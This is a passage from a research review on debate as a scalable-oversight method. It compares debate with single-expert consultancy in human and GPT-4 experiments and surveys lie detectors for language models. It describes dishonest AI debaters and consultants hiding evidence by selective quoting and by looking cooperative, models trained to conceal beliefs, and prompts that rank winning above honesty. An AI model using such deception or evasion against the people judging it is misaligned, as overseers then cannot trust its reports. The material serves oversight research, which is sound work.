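From these four conditions, Michael and colleagues infer that debate gets more accurate and consultancy less accurate as the experts become more skilled. That would be good news for debate, since future models will presumably be more skilled. But they found no significant difference between either GPT-4 condition and either human condition. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill, because its training had encouraged it to be helpful and honest.

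Later work with models gives the trend some support. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) described a follow-up in which the researchers trained a Llama model to debate. Debate was the only protocol tested in which judge accuracy rose significantly as the debaters became stronger. Michael listed the human experiment's single domain as a caveat and noted that Google DeepMind's tests on tasks without a hidden text had not favored debate.

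### Where the wrong verdicts came from

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often with more than one label. Only 24 of these sessions were debates. In 11 of them (46%), the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition. In 21%, the debaters had not properly responded to each other. Some judges had also stopped too early.

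Michael and colleagues find the 46% figure encouraging because a more skilled honest debater would use the evidence better, though they concede that dishonest debaters would improve too. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as consultants become more skilled.

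The 46% is less encouraging for interactive judging, because questions are supposed to help when a real debater overlooks something. In those 11 debates, the judge could have asked for the missing evidence, but either didn't think to ask or asked and didn't get it. The labels don't show which. Measuring how much questions helped would also require knowing how many of the 130 correct verdicts depended on an answer the judge had asked for, and the researchers didn't label the correct verdicts.

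### The gap measures the second debater

Judges in both human conditions could ask questions, direct the argument and stop when they liked. The conditions were designed to differ only in whether the debater had an opponent. The 10-point gap therefore estimates the effect of adding a second debater when the judge can already ask questions, not the effect of the questions themselves.

The experiment doesn't show whether judges' questions widened or narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy. Without questions, a dishonest consultant could leave out every awkward passage and never have to explain why, so judges' accuracy in consultancy might have been much lower than 74%. In debate, an opponent could still bring up those passages. Questions may therefore have made debate's advantage look smaller.

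Judges had more turns in consultancy than in debate but were less accurate. This suggests that a judge's questions are a poor substitute for an informed opponent, which fits the 52% figure above. But the number of rounds doesn't show how much an extra question helps, because judges decided when to stop and their longest sessions were probably the ones where they were struggling.

In the statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, some judges did far better than others in GPT-4 consultancies, beyond what their general skill would predict. The estimated variance of this effect was 2.8, compared with 0.6 in GPT-4 debates and 0.3 in human consultancies. A judge facing a single consultant has to decide what to ask without help from an opposing debater, so some of this variation may reflect skill at questioning. The estimate must be rough, though, because it rests on only 76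 sessions spread over the judges.

The timing of the experiment complicates even the comparison between debate and consultancy. Data collection began in February, but the researchers did not develop the consultancy condition until June, and they added GPT-4 to the platform in July. Participants joined and left over those months, and some worked much faster than others. By the time the consultancies began, the regular judges had plenty of practice at reconstructing a story from quotes, which should have helped them, but their inexperience at questioning a lone consultant should have hurt their performance.

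It's hard to say which effect was stronger. The second model corrects for who was judging, but not for how much practice each judge had. The team also held regular sessions where participants discussed what had gone wrong. These started when most people already knew how to judge a human debate, so the discussions focused on consultancy and GPT-4. Any benefit would have been mainly in the conditions that debate was compared with.

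### Pilots without a judge's turn

Michael and colleagues came closest to testing interaction in pilots in autumn 2022, before the main experiment. They tried debates in which the judge said nothing and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. They abandoned this version for three reasons.

Debaters often couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, so an opponent could bait them into arguing it repeatedly. Judges sometimes had basic confusions about the story that neither debater cleared up. Many debates ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case already was. The researchers suggest this last problem is an example of the "curse of knowledge", in which a person who has read the whole story finds it hard to imagine how little a few quotes convey to somebody who hasn't.

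These are sensible reasons to give the judge a turn, and they match the practical argument for public questions. But Michael and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the pilots, so the evidence is the impression of the people who ran them. The researchers also gave the judge several powers at once, so the pilots can't show whether one of these powers alone would have been enough. A question can clear up a basic confusion, but an overconfident honest debater may only need to see that the judge's credence is stuck at 40%, which the judge could report without asking anything. If debates end too early because the debaters choose when to stop, the obvious remedy is to let someone else choose.

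### Two earlier studies without questions

The other indirect evidence comes from two studies in which judges read arguments about QuALITY questions and could not reply. Neither study found that the arguments helped. The later experiment let judges ask questions and got a positive result, so the judges' questions may explain the difference.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers for the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The writers argued for either the correct or the incorrect answer, using up to 500 characters and one to three quotes from the story for each argument. They earned $0.10 when a judge chose the correct answer they had defended and $0.50 when a judge chose the incorrect one, because the incorrect answer is harder to defend. The final dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

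The judges were 194 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds to look at the story alone, the story with quotes, or the story with quotes and arguments. About half of the questions used a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best distractor. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the quotes helped but the arguments added no further benefit.

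In a survey of 91 of these judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges who read the quotes did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Judges were also more likely to choose an answer with more quotes. Each extra quote raised an answer's share of the choices by 4.2 percentage points when judges also saw the arguments.

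Parrish and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that neither writer had replied to the other. In the second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), ten writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers also replaced the crowdworkers with 16 freelancers, the better half of the 32 who had done a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

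Judges who saw the story and the quotes but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. The other responses were wrong answers or abstentions. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid off unless a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%. After that, judges were wrong about 13% of the time whether or not they saw arguments. Seeing the arguments made no significant difference in any of these comparisons.

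Poor writing doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the rebuttals supporting the correct answer and 85% of those supporting the incorrect one clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. The researchers also noticed that some questions, such as what mood a story has, were matters of interpretation where both answers were defensible but one was better.

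### Why the studies don't isolate questioning

The two earlier studies differ from the 2023 experiment in much more than the judge's questions:

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Human debate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Until the judge stops, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Possible in every round |
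| Debaters see the judge's credence | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only the debaters' quotes |
| Who answers criticism | Nobody | Nobody: the rebuttals attack the first arguments, and the exchange ends there | The debater who made the argument |
| Quotes per side | Up to 3 quotes of 250 characters | The same, plus any added in the rebuttal | Up to 250 characters per round |
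| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 participants, mostly competitive debaters |
| Judge's answer | A choice | A seven-point scale with an option to abstain | A probability |
| Comparison condition | Quotes without arguments, or the story alone | Quotes without arguments | Consultancy |

The questions also differed. The 2023 filters removed those that a sentence or two could settle and those on which careful readers disagreed, so they probably removed some questions of interpretation too. This is one reason Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the 84% with the earlier accuracy figures.

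Access to the story may matter more than the questions do. A judge who can search the text can check claims without the debaters and may reasonably ignore them, while a judge who sees only quotes has to rely on the debate. In the one-turn study, judges could click on a quote to see it in context. The 2023 judges had to ask for that context, so in a sense their questions replaced a feature the earlier judges had.

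The difference in comparison conditions is an even bigger obstacle. The earlier studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotes from both sides, while the 2023 experiment tested whether two experts are better than one. Both results can be true if an opponent helps mainly by adding quotes that a dishonest consultant would have left out, and the arguments around those quotes contribute little. The 2023 experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotes without arguments.

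Carro and colleagues discuss these studies and attribute the contrast to the hidden text, without mentioning the questions. Their own experiment with human judges also suggests that questions aren't essential. The judges could only read the debates, but their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% afterwards (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

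The starting point was low because the design aimed for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and 57.6% is still not far above chance. But people evidently can learn something from only reading a debate. None of these participants could ask questions, so we don't know how much more they would have learned by doing so.

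## How judges' questions expose a dishonest side, and when they fail

Transcripts help show how a judge's question catches a lie. Michael and colleagues printed several in full, including two in which human judges faced the same question about the same story. One was a debate, and the other was a consultancy, with a single dishonest consultant and no opponent. The researchers chose this pair because the debate succeeded and the consultancy failed, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

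### The same question with and without an opponent

The story, "The Cool War", is a spy farce. Pashkov, a Russian agent, goes to Stockholm to kidnap an American colonel and take his place. Along the way he sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The wrong answer, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, fits the Cold War setting and Pashkov's remark to them that he favors "any disturbance close to the United States".

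The judge starts at 50% on the correct answer. The honest debater opens with the Cubans' arrest and their complaint that "a fat little Russian" framed them, and mentions a plan involving an ambulance. The dishonest debater opens with the line about a disturbance. The judge drops to 30%, wrongly objecting that the honest debater's evidence never mentions arms.

The judge then asks the honest debater how the ambulance is relevant and whether the fat little Russian is Pashkov. The honest debater explains that Pashkov uses the ambulance to swap places with the colonel, and quotes Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The judge also asks the dishonest debater to respond to this version of the story and to quote the whole passage about the arms sale. The dishonest debater says the ambulance seems irrelevant and quotes only a later part of the sale. The judge's credence rises to 60%, partly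 because the judge noticed their own misreading.

The judge now says that the honest debater wins if Pashkov was framing the Cubans. The honest debater quotes two sentences from the story. In one, Pashkov drops an invoice he took from the Cubans onto the front seat of a stolen car. In the other, an officer reports finding the car with an invoice for six cases of ammunition. The dishonest debater, pressed again for the passage about the sale, finally quotes part of it, including the moment Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The judge's confidence in the honest debater rises to 99%, because the honest debater's evidence comes later in the story and the dishonest debater hasn't contested it.

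The questions made the honest debater explain evidence the judge hadn't understood, and made the dishonest debater hand over a passage that supported the other side. We can't tell whether the honest debater would have brought up the invoice without being asked.

The judge in the consultancy worked much harder but got a worse result. The consultant, who was defending the wrong answer, took 11 turns. The judge asked for evidence of Pashkov's intentions, a plot summary, the first and last 500 characters of the story, and proof that "Pashkov" wasn't the colonel in disguise. The judge also asked an excellent question, which was what a dishonest debater would quote in favor of the other answer. The judge ended with 40% credence in the correct answer.

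The consultant nearly gave the answer away. Its third turn included Pashkov pocketing the invoice. Its fifth mentioned the Cubans' arrest, and then it ran out of quote allowance and offered to continue next time. The quotes are marked with their positions in the story, which show that the exchange about the "fat little Russian" begins about a dozen words later. But the judge asked for a plot summary instead of letting the consultant continue. The summary left out the planted invoice but included a quote that starts fewer than 30 words after it.

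By then the judge had seen Pashkov take the invoice and knew about the arrest, but not how the two were connected. The honest debater had read the story and knew which sentences connected them. The judge could have uncovered those sentences by asking questions, but only if the judge had known where to look. When submitting the verdict, the judge remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

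Having the right evidence isn't always enough, either. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, the honest one mentioned the invoice in its opening statement and quoted a passage about it in the fourth round. The dishonest one accepted that Pashkov had framed the Cubans and argued that this, too, caused trouble near the United States. The honest debater never made the obvious reply that the framing took place in Stockholm. After seven rounds, the judge called the argument circular and ended with 65% confidence in the correct answer.

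### Asking for the missing words

Another hand-picked transcript shows that a judge can succeed against a lone dishonest consultant. In the story "Muck Man", changelings are people whose bodies have been altered for life on hostile planets. The judge had to identify the main benefit of becoming one. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labor and reduced prison sentences.

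Early on, the consultant quoted a fragment about some planets where the "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". When the judge asked to see more of the passage, the consultant supplied the words before the fragment and claimed that the rest of the paragraph was about changelings' powers. A few turns later, the judge was 75% confident in the wrong answer.

The judge then asked the consultant to fill in the text between two earlier quotes. This revealed a law that let convicts earn their freedom by serving one year as a changeling for every five years of their sentence. About 20 words just before the law were missing, so the judge asked for them by their position in the text. The consultant quoted the start and end of the gap but left out the middle. When the judge insisted on the rest, the consultant gave the seven words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".

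That was hard to reconcile with the idea that superhuman powers were the main attraction. Over these three replies, the judge's credence in the correct answer rose from 25% to 35%, then 60%, then 90%. The consultant's last argument, that shorter sentences were only a secondary benefit, left it at 90%.

The table shows the credence in the correct answer over the three human sessions. Turn 0 is the judge's opening credence.

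| Turns taken by each expert | "The Cool War", debate | "The Cool War", consultancy | "Muck Man", consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | | 30% | 25% |
| 6 | | 50% | 35% |
| 7 | | 50% | 60% |
| 8 | | 54% | 90% |
| 9 | | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | | 50% | |
| 11 | | 40% | |

The successful requests specified exactly what the consultant had to reveal. When asked for the words between two numbered positions, the consultant had to supply them or visibly fail to, and the judge counted evasions against the consultant. A general request for "evidence" would have let the consultant choose what to show. Specific requests worked because the software verified quotes and numbered their positions. Otherwise, the consultant could have invented harmless text to fill the gap.

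The judge was also lucky that the decisive sentence was right next to a quote the consultant had chosen. Michael and colleagues call the success atypical for consultancy, and they expect this kind of interrogation to be harder with larger bodies of evidence.

### Tactics and countermoves

The researchers wrote down the advice that came out of the participants' feedback sessions. Much of it concerns how to question a lone consultant.

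One recommended tactic was for judges to ask for the text between quotes, preferably by exact line numbers. This works best against quotation out of context, since the words that change a quote's meaning are often close to it. A consultant can stall by supplying only part of the missing text or by using up the quote allowance on something else. Asking for an explanation of the expanded quotes may also force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction.

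If the damaging passage is far from anything the consultant has quoted, the judge can sample parts of the story that the consultant hasn't covered, even at random. A dishonest consultant can't influence a random choice, and random questions work in interactive proofs for the same reason. But each turn's sample covers less than 2% of an average story, so even ten separate samples would cover only about 18%. The judge in "The Cool War" used two turns to see the beginning and end of the story, as the advice suggests, but neither contained the decisive sentences.

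A judge can also describe a version of the plot in which the other answer is right and ask the consultant to respond. Participants found that this made both honest and dishonest consultants search harder for evidence against that version, which gave dishonest ones more chances to expose themselves. Near the end of the "Muck Man" debate, for example, the judge set out an interpretation and asked what it had missed. The consultant's reply didn't address the main claims, and the judge took that as a reason to stop.

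The wording of a request matters too. If a judge asks for evidence supporting the other answer, a dishonest consultant can say that there isn't any. This is harder to do when the judge asks for evidence that disproves the other answer, because the consultant has to produce some.

Consultants were also advised that a dishonest one could do better by looking cooperative than by denying that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. A denial might make the judge wonder why the question writer had offered a baseless option. The consultant in "The Cool War" seemed cooperative by volunteering the arrest as the best evidence for the other side, but added that it would be a "tough sell", and the judge moved towards the wrong answer. The advice to judges therefore warns them not to believe an expert just because the expert engages with them.

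The same people served as judges and consultants, so they learned the tactics and how to counter them at the same time. Michael and colleagues report no success rate for any single tactic, so the list is best read as advice from experienced participants.

### Silence from one expert and from two

The consultant's denial works because an honest consultant might say the same thing. Khan and colleagues describe this problem in their own consultancies. If no contrary evidence appears, either none exists and the consultant is honest, or the consultant is dishonest and hiding it.

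In one of the New York University consultancies, the judge had to decide whether the highest position any woman held on a planet in the story "The Desert and the Stars" was servant or farmer. The judge asked whether the story mentioned farmers. The honest consultant, defending the correct answer, "servant", said no, and then quoted a few passages about farming that didn't mention women. The judge gave the correct answer a probability of 98% but commented that the consultant could have left out key evidence. A dishonest consultant could have given much the same replies.

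A denial is weak evidence if a dishonest consultant would give it almost as often as an honest one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an honest consultant says "there's nothing like that in the story" 90% of the time, and a dishonest one says it 80% of the time. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the consultant is honest should move only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, after hearing the denial. Asking again won't help much if the consultant would repeat the denial either way.

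A judge can learn from an opponent's silence, because an opponent who wants to win has every reason to speak up if they can. Suppose the opponent would find and quote a contradiction 80% of the time if one existed, and never if none did. A judge who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and sees the opponent leave it unchallenged, should raise that estimate to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83%. The judge in "The Cool War" debate reasoned this way when weighing the dishonest debater's failure to contest the evidence.

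This inference depends on how reliably the opponent finds contradictions. If the opponent would find the contradiction only half the time, the same silence should raise the judge's confidence in the claim to only 67%. This is a concern with the debaters tested so far. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, the correct debater had chosen quotes poorly in 67% of the cases where the judge ruled wrongly. Often the story contained a quote that would have disproved the other side's claim, but nobody used it. A judge who treats every unanswered claim as confirmed will therefore sometimes accept a false claim because the opponent missed the evidence against it.

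An interactive judge can reduce this risk by asking the opponent whether they dispute a claim, which gives an opponent who overlooked it a reason to check. The judge can't test a lone consultant's denial this way, because nobody else has read the story. Judges in the New York University study agreed that human consultancies felt much harder than debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

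### How often dishonest experts succeed

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, and judges failed to extract key evidence in 52% of all consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. The 52% slightly understates how common this failure was when consultants deceived their judges, because the total includes wrong verdicts in which the judge disbelieved an honest consultant.

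If half of the 96 human consultancies had a dishonest consultant, a 40% deception rate means about 19 successful deceptions. The judge's failure to extract the evidence played a part in 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts (52%), which by this rough calculation is about two-thirds of the deceptions.

Khan and colleagues, who used language models as consultants, found the same failure in 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts. In another 14%, the judge sided with an incorrect consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. These figures combine interactive consultancies with static ones, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, so we can't use the 74% to determine whether people or models are better at extracting evidence.

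A debater who ignores the judge's questions seems to be a smaller problem. Khan and colleagues attributed only 5% of wrong debate verdicts to the debater arguing for the correct answer failing to address the judge's concerns. That figure includes static debates, where the judge couldn't ask questions, so the share among interactive debates could be higher.

The advice from the feedback sessions suggests why judges caught GPT-4 in 87% of its dishonest consultancies. Judges found that GPT-4 often revealed its dishonesty when they asked about the other answer, and that asking it to summarize the whole story could bring out the correct answer. They also learned to distrust arguments with few or irrelevant quotes. A newer model, or one trained to win, may not show the same signs.

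More questioning can also make a judge suspicious of everybody. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds with model judges, whose accuracy rose over the rounds. Both incorrect and correct consultants became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues think the questions made the judge less inclined to defer to the consultant. So some of the gain in accuracy may have come from general skepticism instead of from exposing particular lies.

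Hand-picked transcripts can't show how often a question changes a judge's mind for the better, but Michael and colleagues also printed five human debates and five human consultancies chosen at random. In the four debates that ended correctly, the judge already favored the right answer after the opening statements. In the debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", for example, the judge's question only strengthened a correct opinion. The judge was 85% confident in the right answer before asking the dishonest debater for evidence that a character had lied. The debater had none, and the judge ended at 99%.

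Questions seemed to matter more in the five random consultancies. After the consultant's first turn, three of the judges were still at 50%, and all three reached the correct answer after further questions. However, all five consultants happened to be honest, so the questions helped them make their case, but there were no lies to expose. Ten sessions are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that dramatic reversals like the one in "The Cool War" are not the usual way a judge gets a debate right.

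### When questions expose the honest side

Cross-examination can expose false statements, which usually helps the judge decide which answer is correct because the dishonest side has more to hide. But the honest debater can also make a false statement, and a good question that exposes it can lead the judge to choose the wrong answer.

One debate about the story "Stalemate in Space" asked whether one character trusted another or manipulated her. The honest debater lied about who killed a character named Kane, though the killing had little to do with the question. When the judge asked both sides to settle the point, the dishonest debater showed that only two people were on the balcony at the time, which made the honest debater's invented killer unlikely. The judge had earlier put 75% on the correct answer but ended with 99% on the wrong one.

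An honest mistake can be just as damaging. One of the randomly chosen debates was about why the story "Jupiter's Joke" has that title. The honest debater said that some emeralds were on Jupiter, but they were actually on Mars. The dishonest debater called this a lie, and the judge asked the honest debater to explain it. The honest debater admitted the error and reasonably pointed out that it didn't affect the answer. The judge ruled for the dishonest debater with 90% confidence, citing the supposed lies as sufficient reason.

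Exposed falsehoods from the honest side contributed to two of the wrong debate verdicts (8%) and one of the wrong consultancy verdicts (4%), so the problem was uncommon. A judge can reduce it by asking whether the disputed fact would change the answer before deciding how much a false statement should count.

### Follow-up questions for lying models

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models have also tested follow-up questions, though usually without a debate or a human judge. They train most of their detectors on examples of lies and truths. Some detectors use the model's replies, while others, called probes, use its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

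In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four detectors, some of which use follow-up questions. They first prompted 31 models to lie about trivia, and half of these prompts included an instruction to maintain the lie when challenged. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning.

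On these trained models, the three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning got much worse. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on lies and on truths so that guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The best of the three was a probe trained on conversations that include a follow-up question. A detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. A debate judge normally sees only what the debaters choose to say, so the weaker results are probably more relevant.

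A direct question can fail to expose what a model is hiding. When a user asks one of the trained models whether it believes the user is male or female, it says it doesn't know. But when the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms. A judge could similarly ask for something that depends on the hidden fact without naming it. Story debates give a judge fewer chances to do this, because a dishonest debater knows which answer the judge is trying to test.

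Adding a standard question about honesty doesn't reliably help detect lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a lie-detection probe with and without an added exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model gives a scripted "yes". The exchange made little difference overall when the probe's training data matched the task. Across other datasets, its effect ranged from none to a large improvement for Llama models, but it made the probe somewhat worse for Qwen models.

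A model can sometimes judge its own falsehoods well. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models that often give false answers on topics that are politically sensitive in China. When asked to classify their own answers, these models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This is encouraging because nobody had trained them to lie for the experiment. But unlike a dishonest debater, they weren't trying to win an argument, so they had less reason to defend their earlier answers.

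*Cross-Examiner* (2025) comes closer to what a judge does, since it bases its questions on a model's explanation of an answer. The system breaks the explanation into simple statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. It uses these to write yes-or-no questions, along with the replies a consistent model should give, and counts any mismatch with the actual replies as an inconsistency. An inconsistency doesn't prove that the model is lying, and the system can miss a crucial omission if the rest of the explanation is consistent.

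Omissions are also a problem for lie detectors. In "The Cool War", most of the consultant's quotes were accurate, and the deception depended largely on what the consultant didn't quote. A detector that checks whether each statement is false could pass all the accurate quotes.

Asking follow-up questions to detect lies was already an established idea by 2023. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, some of them close to nonsense. A simple statistical model estimated the chance of a lie from the pattern of answers. The model needed no information about the disputed fact, and it was trained on lies from GPT-3.5 but also worked on other models. When asked follow-up questions about the lie itself, GPT-3.5 stood by it more than 80% of the time.

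The detector runs each question separately, resetting the conversation to the moment just after the suspected lie, so the model can't adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones. Barnes and Christiano proposed a similar rule, under which a debater questions copies of the opponent. In the human consultancies, the judge had to ask questions one after another, and the consultant could remember every reply. This lets a judge build on earlier answers, as in "Muck Man", but it also gives a dishonest consultant time to work out what the judge is looking for.

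## Interactive and static judging compared directly

Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues ruled correctly in about 88% of debates, whether they could question the debaters or only read the arguments. The researchers call this surprising, because judges who can comment can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. No other study with human judges isolates the effect of the questions as well, so it is important to know how large that effect would need to be for the experiment to detect it.

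### How the experiment worked

In each debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued about a science fiction story that the judge couldn't read. For every turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hadn't seen the story, picked the one it found most persuasive. The debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds. The transcript was limited to 900 words, but the prompt set a target of about 100 words per turn, so a typical debate was probably closer to 600. In the interactive version, the judge could comment after the first and second rounds.

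Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and paid them $35 an hour. The judges practised for a week on easier questions, with the correct answer shown after each one, and then spent a week on harder questions without seeing the answers. The researchers kept 21 of them, based on how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. They did not select judges by accuracy, because anyone overseeing a model on questions nobody can check would have to choose judges without knowing the right answers.

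The test used 47 questions, each about a different story. Each judge saw a given question under only one of four protocols, and the assignment rotated from judge to judge so that no protocol got more than its share of good judges or easy questions. Over four weeks, the judges made 953 judgments, four to eight for each combination of question and protocol. The software generated a new transcript for every judgment, even when two judges had the same question and protocol, so that a few unusually good or bad debates couldn't determine the result.

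| Protocol | Who questions the experts | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A human |
| Interactive debate | The human who rules | A human |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A human |
| Interactive consultancy | The human who rules | A human |

The interactive and static debates differed in more than the judge's comments. The interactive debaters' prompt included instructions to answer questions in whatever way best supported their argument and to treat winning as more important than absolute honesty. The static debaters' prompt included neither. Honest and dishonest debaters got the same prompt within each debate, but the extra instructions may have helped the dishonest ones more. If so, they would have hidden some of the benefit of the judge's questions.

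### Two consultancies with questions

Debate beat consultancy in both the static (*p* = 0.001) and interactive (*p* = 0.048) versions. Overall, judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

The consultant had to answer questions in both settings, from a model in the static one and from a human in the interactive one. The two *p*-values therefore don't show that consultancy partly catches up once the judge can ask questions. Testing what questions add to consultancy would have required a version in which nobody questioned the consultant, like the protocol that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call Propaganda.

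The human questioners may have been slightly better than the model. Debate accuracy was the same in both versions, so the larger *p*-value with human questioners suggests a smaller gap between debate and consultancy, and therefore more accurate consultancy. Assuming an ordinary two-sided test with equal numbers of judgments, the gap would be roughly 7 points with human questioners and 11 with the model. These figures are only reconstructed from the *p*-values, and the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

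Khan and colleagues had the impression that people asked more pointed questions, and two of their sample transcripts fit this. In one, a dishonest consultant claimed that a character called Conners was upset because a senator had told him off. The human judge asked for a passage that mentioned a senator. The consultant quoted a line about somebody getting a senator's secretary drunk. The judge replied that this line didn't show a senator confronting Conners, and asked whether the story contained such a scene or the consultant was just inferring it. The consultant admitted the text described no direct confrontation, and the judge finished 85% confident in the correct answer.

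In the other transcript, GPT-4-Turbo questioned an honest consultant about how an agency prevents crime. The wrong answer was that it uses brain implants. GPT-4-Turbo asked for evidence that would confirm or rule out the implants. The consultant said the story never mentioned any, and GPT-4-Turbo then asked for conclusive evidence against them, which no quote could provide. These questions put very little pressure on the consultant, but they did no harm, as the human who read the exchange was still 95% confident in the correct answer.

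### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The questions may have had an effect even though accuracy was identical. The interval below is a rough calculation from the published totals, not a figure that Khan and colleagues reported.

Dividing 953 judgments by four protocols gives about 238 each. If accuracy is 88% in both kinds of debate, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 238) ≈ 0.030

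The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 percentage points, in each direction, so a much larger effect is unlikely.

However, 6 points is a lot when static judges were wrong in only 12% of debates. The result is compatible with questions halving that error rate or raising it by half.

The real interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats all the judgments as independent although they came from only 21 people and 47 questions. Rotating the questions prevents one protocol from getting all the easy ones. But if questioning the debaters helps with some stories and hurts with others, or if only a few judges know how to do it well, the average effect depends on which stories and judges were in the experiment. If this doubled the variance, the interval would be about 8 points either way.

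For an 80% chance of detecting a smaller improvement, from 88% to 91%, researchers would need around 1,600 judgments per protocol, nearly seven times as many.

The earlier trials can't supply the missing comparison between static and interactive debate. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments before the main test, but only the first included both protocols. It used 32 questions and an older version of GPT-4, without the selection from 16 candidates. Five of the others were static only and one was interactive only. Accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments, as the questions and debaters changed. Comparing interactive debates from one experiment with static debates from another could therefore produce a difference of several points unrelated to the judge's questions.

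There may also have been little room for improvement. In the original QuALITY study, people who could read the whole story got 89% of the HARD questions right. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of these readers had answered correctly, so they expect their own set to have a ceiling above 89%. But even a perfect interactive judge could have beaten the static judges by only 12 points.

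### Why the questions may not have helped

The researchers read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, which gives some idea of how much a judge's questions could have achieved. The first two columns below come from their analysis, and the last is an untested judgment about each cause.

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Could a judge's question have helped? |
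|---|---|---|
| The honest debater chose poor quotes | 67% | Yes, if the debater can find better ones |
| The honest debater didn't properly answer the opponent | 26% | Yes |
| Quotes can't easily show that the correct answer is right | 26% | Probably not |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% | Only if the question reveals the mistake |
| The correct answer depends on a large inference | 14% | Probably not |
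| The debate was hard to follow | 9% | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a verdict could have several causes. They also combine static and interactive debates, so they don't show whether honest debaters chose better quotes when a judge could ask for them. Khan and colleagues released all the transcripts, so somebody could check this without running another experiment.

In one of their examples, a question from the judge might have helped. In the story, Paul and the narrator tell each other why they came to Earth. Paul is researching a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The honest debater quoted Paul's line about meat in all three rounds, the dishonest debater quoted the narrator's line about tourists, and each claimed that Paul was speaking. The judge complained that no verified text showed who was speaking, and leaned towards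 the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

In the sentence right after the line about tourists, Paul frowns and objects that this could spoil a lot of good meat, so it's fairly clear that he wasn't the one scouting for tourists. The judge asks no questions in the transcript, but the judge's written explanation is close to a question. Asking for the words after the disputed quote would probably have settled the matter.

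Cases like this could be quite common without showing up in the results. If 12% of debates end in the wrong verdict and 67% of those involve poor quotes, the problem affects about 8% of all debates. A judge whose questions corrected half of these verdicts would raise accuracy by about 4 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error.

It's also possible that questions rescue very few of them. A debater that overlooked the best quote at first may overlook it again when the judge asks for evidence. The debaters already had the whole story, so a question can tell them where to look but doesn't give them any new information. Asking for more explanation is unlikely to be enough, because in a survey of 16 of the judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

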